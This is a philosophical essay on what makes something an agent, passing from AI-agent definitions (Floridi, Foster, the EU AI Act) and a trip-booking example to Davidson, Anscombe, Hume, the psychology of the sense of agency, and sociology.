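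*From AI to Octopi and Back* objects that the three criteria count too many things as agents. It argues that an octopus's tentacles meet them but aren't agents, because nobody can meaningfully interpret what they do in isolation. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a tentacle is an agent at a level that includes only the tentacle, and part of an agent at a level that includes the whole animal. They could add that some levels suit a question better than others. In one of Floridi's examples, a list of suppliers and prices is useful for ordering wine but not for judging its taste. Similarly, to find out why a tentacle is reaching into a crevice, an observer should probably look at the whole octopus.

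The reply is good, but it makes the choice of level depend on the question being asked rather than on what the observer cannot see. The customer's level may be the best for learning to use a program but poor for deciding who should answer for its mistakes. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The customer's inability to read the code does not answer that question.

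### Being told what to achieve but not how

Definitions written for recent AI systems put more weight on who decides the steps. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues listed characteristics that make a system more agentic, rather than giving a strict definition. One was the ability to reach a goal without being told how. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues found that later definitions mainly add that an agent can break a complex task into smaller ones and carry them out with limited human supervision.

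Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. In Carro and Lagnado's summary, agents can perform increasingly complex and impactful actions towards goals, in several domains, "with limited external control". The last condition closely matches one half of the two-part account. The other half concerns whether behaviour succeeds, while "impactful" suggests that "efficacy" concerns the size of a system's effects. An agent that paid a large sum into the wrong bank account would have had an impact without succeeding.

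The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines "AI system" rather than "agent", but its wording on autonomy is similar. It describes systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble explains as some independence from human involvement and some ability to work without human intervention. An AI system must also infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs, which excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The definition does not depend on whether anyone can see how the system works.

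Miehling and colleagues come closer to requiring effectiveness. They build on the definition by Kenton and colleagues that distinguished the mouse from the rock. A system has what they call functional agency if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts to maintain or improve its performance when that relationship changes. A thermostat fails this test, as it failed the earlier one. The agent must have freedom over its means, but somebody else can set its goal.

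In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts agents with processes, the running programs that an operating system manages: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster's agent has a goal, a memory that persists between interactions, and a set of available actions and observations. It also has a *policy generator*, which works out courses of action while the agent is running.

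Foster's definition of an agent as a policy generator excludes a lot of software that runs unattended. A Kubernetes operator, for example, keeps a group of computers in a state that an engineer has specified. It may run for months without help, but it is not an agent by this definition because it corrects any drift in a way the engineer chose in advance. Remote Agent, a spacecraft control program that made its own plans about 25 years ago, is a harder case. Foster answers that it planned within an explicit model that engineers built beforehand. A current AI agent often has to find out while working what a tool will do and whether it can undo the result.

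An agent can meet Foster's definition even when an engineer can foresee everything it will do. Foster accepts that the underlying model is a fixed function while it is in use. Suppose an engineer removes all randomness from an agent and first runs a copy in a perfect simulation of the websites it will visit. The copy will take every step that the agent takes later, so the engineer can foresee them all. The agent still works out its steps from a goal, which is what Foster's definition requires. A defender of the two-part account could argue that steps nobody has specified are bound to be hidden, because, as Foster points out, an agent's plan doesn't exist until somebody supplies the goal. Nobody can inspect the plan before then, but they may be able to afterwards.

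Foster treats opacity as a fault to repair. Agents act when no one is watching, and by the time someone notices a problem, the choices that caused it may be long past. Foster's remedies include tracing how the agent made each decision, monitoring it as it runs and giving it a budget. An agent with these controls would be easier to govern and would still be fully an agent.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) says that "complete" agency includes an observable record of what the system did, as well as the capacity to judge whether and when to act. Dias Ferreira imagines an assistant that receives a critical warning from its user's work, several messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. It has to decide which of these justifies an interruption. Sometimes the right decision is to keep quiet, and without a record nobody could tell good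 judgement from a failure to notice.

### Three ways to book a trip

Suppose a traveller has to be in Lisbon by nine on Monday morning and can spend £400. They could use any of three programs.

- *A fixed script.* The traveller has written it, step by step. At midnight it checks two airlines, buys the cheapest direct flight under £250 and books a particular hotel. If any step fails, it stops.
- *An AI agent with a full record.* The traveller gives it only the goal. It finds no direct flight, so it tries flying to Porto and taking a train, and asks two hotels about late arrivals. It records everything that affects its choices, and the traveller can follow why each step comes next.
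- *An AI agent without a record.* It is the same agent with the record switched off, and the traveller sees only the tickets.

Both AI agents remember earlier trips, and both stopped booking 5 a.m. flights after the traveller complained about one. The traveller can't intervene once they start. The full record is an idealisation, because the reasoning a language model displays can be misleading.

| What the definition requires | Script | AI agent, full record | AI agent, no record |
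|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works without intervention, communicates, responds and takes the initiative | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Is simplest to describe by its goals | No | Probably | Yes |
| Is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, at the level the traveller can see | No | No | Yes |
| Pursues complex goals in several domains with limited external control | No | Yes | Yes |
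| Works out its own steps from a goal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counts as an AI system under the EU's Act | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judges when to act and leaves a record ("complete" agency) | No | Possibly | No |
| Is effective, with workings the traveller can't fully see or can't fully control | No | Yes | Yes |

The script is doubtful in the second row because it runs unattended but takes no initiative beyond following a schedule. The agent with a record probably passes the third row because "it wants to be in Lisbon by nine" is much shorter than the record. Its place in the fourth row depends on the record showing how memory changes the agent's choices, so that the traveller sees a fixed rule for learning.

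Only Floridi and Sanders's criteria and Dias Ferreira's complete agency treat the two AI agents differently, and they do so in opposite directions. The two-part account agrees with the majority, but for the agent with a full record, it agrees only because the traveller can't intervene. Limited visibility doesn't change the result in the last row, since the traveller can't control the agent without a record either.

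Suppose the agent with a full record also has a button that lets the traveller change or reject any step before it happens. By the two-part account, it stops being an agent for the traveller, who can now see and override everything. Current definitions don't clearly imply this. Miehling and colleagues' picture of an agentic system includes a person who authorises some of the agents' actions. Foster recommends surrounding an agent with small, trusted checks that can block a dangerous action regardless of what the agent proposes, but an agent behind such checks still works out what to do.

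These definitions therefore depend on whether anyone has specified the steps, whereas the account depends on whether the observer can specify them. The same difference appeared in law, between having a right to control and using it. If the traveller goes to bed without touching the button, they have left every step to the agent, although they could have set each one.

A defender could adjust the account so that control counts as limited whenever the observer leaves some steps unspecified. The agent with the button would then still count as an agent, but so would a dishwasher, whose owner only presses "start". To exclude the dishwasher, the defender would have to point out that its manufacturer specified the steps. But whether anybody specified them is a fact about the machine's history, and it is the same for the owner, the manufacturer and a passer-by. The adjusted account would fit current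 usage in computing quite well, but it would no longer depend on the observer.

The effectiveness condition fits computing's definitions less well. Suppose an AI agent is asked to book a trip to Portugal and keeps booking hotels in Lisbon, Ohio. By the two-part account it isn't an agent, at least for booking trips to Portugal. It would still be an agent under most of the definitions in the table, because it pursues the goal, however badly. Foster would judge it by whether its decisions were reasonable given its information and resources, but treats that as a question about whether an agent is behaving correctly. Miehling and colleagues have more reason to exclude it if it never adapts.

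### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle think it is a mistake to treat agency as something that a system has, perhaps to some degree, as nearly all these definitions do. They borrow a framework from the linguistic anthropologists N.J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, in which agency has two sides. *Flexibility* covers determining one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. *Accountability* covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having duties.

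Timaite and Castelle use this framework to assess six definitions from the 1990s, including those of Russell and Norvig, Smithers, and Wooldridge and Jennings. All six include the first two kinds of flexibility. Only one includes any form of accountability. It is by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who expected an agent that benefits from another's actions to return the favour. Timaite and Castelle conclude that the other five leave out what makes something an agent, which is that other people treat it as answerable.

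They would therefore look at how people deal with the booking program to find out whether it is an agent. They would ask whether the traveller blames it for the hotel in Ohio, whether anyone accepts its explanation, and whether the traveller would give it a present and expect one back. Timaite and Castelle thought in 2025 that at least some of these questions sounded absurd. Blame seemed pointless to them partly because models did not keep learning after training. That reason is weaker for an agent with a memory, since a complaint about an early flight can change its next booking.

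An authority can also grant or withdraw this kind of standing. Timaite and Castelle cite California, which has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. They also warn that companies have a motive to present their products as agents, because people may then blame a failure on an opaque model instead of the firm that built it.

Like the two-part account, Timaite and Castelle's view allows a system to be an agent for one person and not for another. But on their view the difference comes from the standards people hold the system to, rather than from what they don't know. Suppose the traveller and the hotel's lawyer have both read the full record of the booking, and neither could have intervened. The traveller blames the program, while the lawyer treats it as a tool and blames the company that sold it. On Timaite and Castelle's view, they can disagree about whether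 the program is an agent. On the two-part account, it must be an agent for both or for neither, because they have the same knowledge and the same lack of control.

Timaite and Castelle also object to calling AI systems "increasingly agentic", quoting the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". But the claim that agency arises between people doesn't imply that it can't be measured. Prices arise between buyers and sellers, and they are measurable quantities. People might likewise hold one program answerable for more than another.

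Whoever is to blame for the result, the traveller also has a practical reason to ask whether the program will find another route if the airport closes. The script won't, but the AI agent might. This flexibility is half of the framework Timaite and Castelle borrow, so it matters even if they reply that it is only flexibility. The traveller can test for it by closing off a route and seeing what the program does.

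## Does the account fit a person's own agency?

Suppose the traveller books the trip to Lisbon personally instead of using software. The observer and the agent are now the same person. The traveller knows why each step comes next and can change any of them, which counts against being an agent on the two-part account. Yet most people would say that they are most clearly agents when they know what they are doing and control it.

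The account can still count the traveller as an agent if part of the mechanism is hidden from them, because limited visibility is enough by itself. Part of the mechanism is always hidden, since the traveller can't say which muscles typed the booking. But this helps the account only if the hidden part is relevant to why the typing is the traveller's own action.

### Acting for a reason

Philosophers usually explain action by starting from intention. *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (Davidson, 1963) describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch intentionally, because he wanted light, but he did not intentionally alert the prowler. On this view, an event is someone's action if it is intentional under at least one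 description, so alerting the prowler is still something the man did.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who moves his arm up and down to pump water into a house and poison the people inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* adds that he might also be making a funny shadow on the rock behind him. Anscombe's test is to ask him why he is doing each of these things. The pumping is intentional if he says he is doing it to fill the tank, but making the shadow is not if he replies that he didn't know he was doing it.

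Davidson added that reasons are causes, which Anscombe denied. For him, a reason consists of wanting or otherwise favouring something and believing that the action will serve that end. But someone can have a reason for doing something and do it for a different reason. A person may want to lose weight and know that running helps, yet go running only because a friend dared them to. Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if the person acted *because* of it, and that this "because" is best understood as causal.

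The standard theory in the philosophy of action grew out of this idea. Schlosser (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, summarises it as the view that an event is an intentional action when it is caused in the right way by mental states that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. Many philosophers now treat intentions as mental states distinct from combinations of desires and beliefs.

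The theory doesn't mention an observer or require an action to succeed. Davidson imagines a naval officer who presses a button to call for tea. The button instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. Although the officer gets no tea, sinking the ship is still something he did. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would have sunk in the same way, but he wouldn't have been the agent.

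### Getting what you want by accident

The hardest part of the theory to explain is "in the right way". In another of Davidson's examples, a climber holds a second man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused what he wanted, yet he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

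The climber got the result he wanted, so getting it can't be what makes a movement an action. A defender of the two-part account could exclude his single slip by defining effectiveness as reliable success, but deviant chains can be reliable too. Suppose an actor has to look frightened on stage, and every night wanting to look frightened makes them so anxious that their hands shake, which convinces the audience. The shaking always serves the actor's purpose, and the actor can neither tell how it comes about nor stop it. It therefore fits the account, but it is not something the actor does. A colleague who shakes their hands deliberately does perform an action, despite having much more control over the movement.

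The defender can also reply, correctly, that the account concerns which *systems* are agents, and that both actors are agents. But a theory of agency should help to distinguish what agents do from what merely happens to them, and in this case the movement with limited control is the one that merely happens.

A causal chain can also go wrong outside the body. Davidson borrows a case in which a gunman misses his victim by a mile, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the usual solution requires the result to come about as the agent planned. That requirement doesn't help much with the climber, because people's plans rarely cover what happens between deciding to move a hand and moving it.

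Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop proposed that the movement must also be sensitive to the agent's reasons, so that different reasons would have produced a correspondingly different movement. If the climber had decided to lower the man gently to a ledge, he would have let the rope out slowly. If he had lost his nerve, he would have released it all at once, whatever he had in mind. This is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues applied to the mouse on the ice. No solution has become standard, and Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

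Even without a solution, these cases show that the mechanism matters. If a doctor traced the climber's loosened grip to panic, that would be evidence that the climber had not acted, whereas tracing it to a decision would be evidence that he had. Seeing the mechanism would help show whether the loosening had been an action or a mere event, but it would not turn an action into a mere event.

### Moving an arm

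People know very little about what happens between deciding to move and moving. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion* that the will moves an arm indirectly. It first affects muscles and nerves, and perhaps something smaller still, and the arm moves only after a long series of events that the person knows nothing about. People learn about the muscles and nerves from anatomy, not by feeling them at work.

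Hume argued that people don't get the idea of power from feeling it in themselves. They know from experience that the will can move the tongue and the fingers but not the heart or the liver, and they can't say why. A man suddenly paralysed in one leg often tries to move it, and is just as conscious of being able to as a healthy person is.

His observation fits limited visibility well. When someone successfully reaches for a cup, their behaviour is effective and most of the intermediate steps are hidden from them. But the liver fits the account even better, because it cleans the blood efficiently and its owner can neither see how it does so nor stop it. People's livers are therefore agents for them on both parts of the account, while their tongues qualify only because the muscles are hidden. Yet people regard talking as something they do, and cleaning the blood as something that happens inside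 them. The relevant difference seems to be control, and having control makes something more a person's own action rather than less.

The idea of a basic action explains how someone can control a movement without knowing the steps. A basic action is one that a person doesn't perform by doing something else first. Someone may vote by raising an arm, but they usually don't have to do anything else to raise it. Davidson accepts that they cause their muscles to contract, but says that this is part of raising the arm and not a separate task. They intend to do whatever is needed to make the arm go up, which includes contracting the muscles. Similarly, someone tying their shoelaces may be unable to describe the finger movements, or to make them without the laces, but they still know that they are moving their fingers in the way that ties laces.

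The operator of the remote-controlled digger was in a similar position, choosing each movement without knowing which valve carried it out. Learning the hydraulics would not make the operator any less of an agent. A physiologist could raise an arm while watching a live display of every nerve and muscle involved, and would still be the one who raised it. All ordinary human movement involves hidden steps, but there is no reason to think that their being hidden makes the movement an action.

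### Feeling in control

Psychologists study the *sense of agency*, which *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* describes as the experience of initiating one's actions and controlling their outcomes. This feeling can be wrong, so it is better evidence of what people believe about their own agency than of whether they have it.

One theory holds that the sense of agency comes from a comparison the brain makes whenever someone moves. The system that controls movement uses a copy of its command to predict what the person will see and feel, and compares this prediction with what they actually see and feel. A match produces the sense of agency, which is disrupted if the two differ. For example, a person using a computer feels in control as long as the cursor goes where they expect, but less so if it starts to drift. According to Schlosser, researchers now think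 this comparison explains only part of the feeling.

If the theory is even partly right, people feel more agency in their own movements when those movements are predictable. In the experiments with gadgets, however, people saw more of a mind in the unpredictable ones. The two results are compatible, because in both cases a failed prediction suggests that the cause lies elsewhere. A person whose cursor drifts feels less in control, and may also begin to suspect that someone else is controlling the computer. But then the two-part account can describe, at best, how people recognise agents *other than themselves*, which is a serious restriction on a theory of what all agency has in common.

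The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people observe themselves much as they observe others. They feel that they caused an action when a matching intention came just before it and they know of no other likely cause. Suppose someone thinks of turning on a lamp, and it comes on a moment later because a friend in the next room has pressed the switch. They may briefly feel that they turned it on. This feeling depends partly on their ignorance of a rival cause, rather than on ignorance of how their own action works.

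Wegner went further and argued that conscious intentions are only previews of actions and don't cause them. Schlosser reports that philosophers have heavily criticised this view and that researchers now widely reject Wegner's explanation of the feeling of agency. People can feel responsible for things they didn't do, but that doesn't show that their intentions have no effect in other cases. Later theories often combine the two ideas. In these theories, the comparison with predicted feedback produces a basic feeling during the movement, while something more like Wegner's self-interpretation affects what people say about it afterwards.

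Because people's reports may depend on what they think a researcher wants to hear, psychologists have looked for indirect measures. The best known is from *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). In the version that *The psychology of volition* describes, people press a button and hear a tone 250 milliseconds later. On some trials they report when they pressed the button, and on others when they heard the tone. They place the press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, so the two seem closer together than they were, an effect that became known as *intentional binding*. If magnetic stimulation of the brain makes the finger move instead, the movement and the tone seem further apart.

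The intentional binding effect is small and depends on timing. In a study by Cravo and colleagues, people lifted a finger, heard a tone after a delay, and judged whether a flash coincided with the tone. The tone seemed 20 to 30 milliseconds early when the delay was fixed at 250 or 300 milliseconds, but they found no such shift when it was 600 milliseconds or varied at random. In a 2026 virtual-reality experiment with 34 people, reported in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, active and passive movements gave similar results at a delay of 200 milliseconds. At 400 and 600 milliseconds, people underestimated the delay more after passive movements than after active ones (*p* = 0.012 and *p* < 0.001), which is the opposite of intentional binding.

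It is also unclear what the binding effect measures. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites recent experiments that found comparable binding without any intended action, and argues that people may just be inferring that one event caused the other. That could also explain the results with magnetic stimulation, since someone whose finger jerks by itself may doubt that they caused the tone. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites further research that points to causation instead of intention, and *The sense of agency in near and far space* says that treating binding as a measure of the sense of agency is a misinterpretation. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, binding weakened as people learned a task, although people generally report a stronger sense of agency when they perform better. People's reports and the research into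 feedback are therefore better evidence than binding that predictability makes people feel more in control.

### Deciding and predicting

A person who says "I'll be late, I always am" is talking about themselves as an observer would. In *Prediction and Decision*, a paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes this kind of prediction from a decision to be late by the reasons involved. A player who predicts that they will lose a match considers evidence, such as how good the opponent is, to answer the question of *whether they will* lose, which they could equally ask about anyone else. A player who decides to lose on purpose considers what would be good about losing to answer the question of *whether to* lose, which they can settle only for themselves.

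Hieronymi argues that predicting a decision can't replace making it. Suppose neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control a volunteer's thoughts, and announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and so predicts the walk. But for the volunteer to go for a walk intentionally, the scientists must also make the volunteer decide to go. The volunteer will then decide by thinking about the attractions of a walk, such as the fresh air, and not about how reliable the chip is.

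Anscombe drew a similar distinction between expressing an intention and estimating what will happen. She compared a man's shopping list with the notes of a detective who is following him. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the detective writes "butter" for that purchase, the mistake is in the notes. She also imagined someone directing a building project that they can't see and get no reports about. If the builders carry out every order, the director knows what they are doing through controlling the work, without observing it. People usually know what they are doing in much the same way, so it is misleading to think of them as observers with an unusually good view of themselves.

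The two-part account would gain support if Spohn and Levi were right that people can't assign probabilities to their own choices while deciding. Hieronymi rejects a closely related idea, that nobody can sensibly make a decision while already certain what it will be. Suppose a friend who knows you well is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust the friend's judgement. You are now confident that you will, but you haven't yet seen for yourself why you should, so you still have to decide. As the reasons become clearer, you see that your friend was right, and nothing prevents you from deciding. An opponent could insist that you must stop thinking about the prediction when you decide, but nothing in the example seems to require that.

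Uncertainty about an outcome is not enough to make it something a person can decide either. In another of Hieronymi's examples, a genetic condition gives someone a 30% chance of a terminal illness, and nothing they do can change this. It makes no sense for them to decide whether to fall ill. A person can decide an outcome when it depends on their decision, whether or not anyone knows the outcome in advance.

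People can also intend something without predicting it. Davidson discusses Paul Grice's example of a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday but may be in prison by then. Grice thought that, strictly speaking, the man can't intend to go unless he is sure that he will. Davidson replied that the man's statement is true, though misleading if he doesn't mention the risk of prison.

Hieronymi also discusses Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. He would do better to decline the invitation or find a way to make himself do the work. Either way, he has to plan around his future decision as if somebody else would make it. He has limited control over that decision, as the account requires, but Hieronymi treats his inability to count on himself as a *defect* of agency.

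### Free from whose control?

The volunteer with the chip is a harder case. Hieronymi's argument implies that the walk is intentional, but many people would still deny that the volunteer is fully an agent while someone else is choosing their thoughts. On the two-part account, the volunteer is also not fully an agent from the scientists' point of view, because the scientists can foresee and set every step. Control by *others* does seem able to reduce a person's agency, but the volunteer would not become less of an agent by taking over the controls.

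Sociologists contrast agency with structure, which includes class, law, custom and the distribution of money. Suppose nearly every boy in a mining town becomes a miner, but one becomes a doctor. A sociologist who knew only about his family and school would have predicted that he would become a miner too, so we would naturally say that he showed agency. This resembles limited visibility, because the structure the sociologist can see doesn't explain what the boy did. But if agency were simply whatever the sociologist couldn't explain, a lottery win that paid for medical school would count as agency too. People might also lose some agency whenever the sociologist added a question to a survey, because their answers could help explain more of what they did.

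In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), the sociologist Anthony Giddens instead tied agency to being able to act differently. A boy who seriously considers medicine but chooses mining can meet this condition, even if everyone in town knew what he would choose. Giddens also thought that social structure both limits action and makes it possible, as the rules of a language let people say new things. On this view, agency depends on social conditions not fixing what a person does, however much a sociologist knows about those conditions. It doesn't depend on success, because miners who go on strike and lose have still exercised agency.

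In everyday talk, a "high-agency" person is someone who finds a way to get what they want. When an airline cancels a flight, most passengers queue at the desk, but a high-agency passenger hires a van, fills it with other stranded travellers and splits the cost. This usage probably fits the two-part account better than any other that applies to people. It requires effectiveness, and friends may be sure that the passenger will get home even though they can't guess how, which is Vingean agency. But the passenger would seem just as high-agency after explaining the whole plan to the queue. They differ from the people in the queue because they don't let the airline's decision settle what they do next, and so have more control over their own steps.

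A defender could therefore revise the account so that an agent's behaviour must be outside the control of everyone except the agent. That would allow for the passenger's self-control and explain why the chip is a threat. But the revised account would depend on the idea of an agent controlling its own behaviour, which is a large part of what a theory of agency has to explain. The standard theory at least offers a possible explanation, which is that the agent's reasons must cause the action in the right way.
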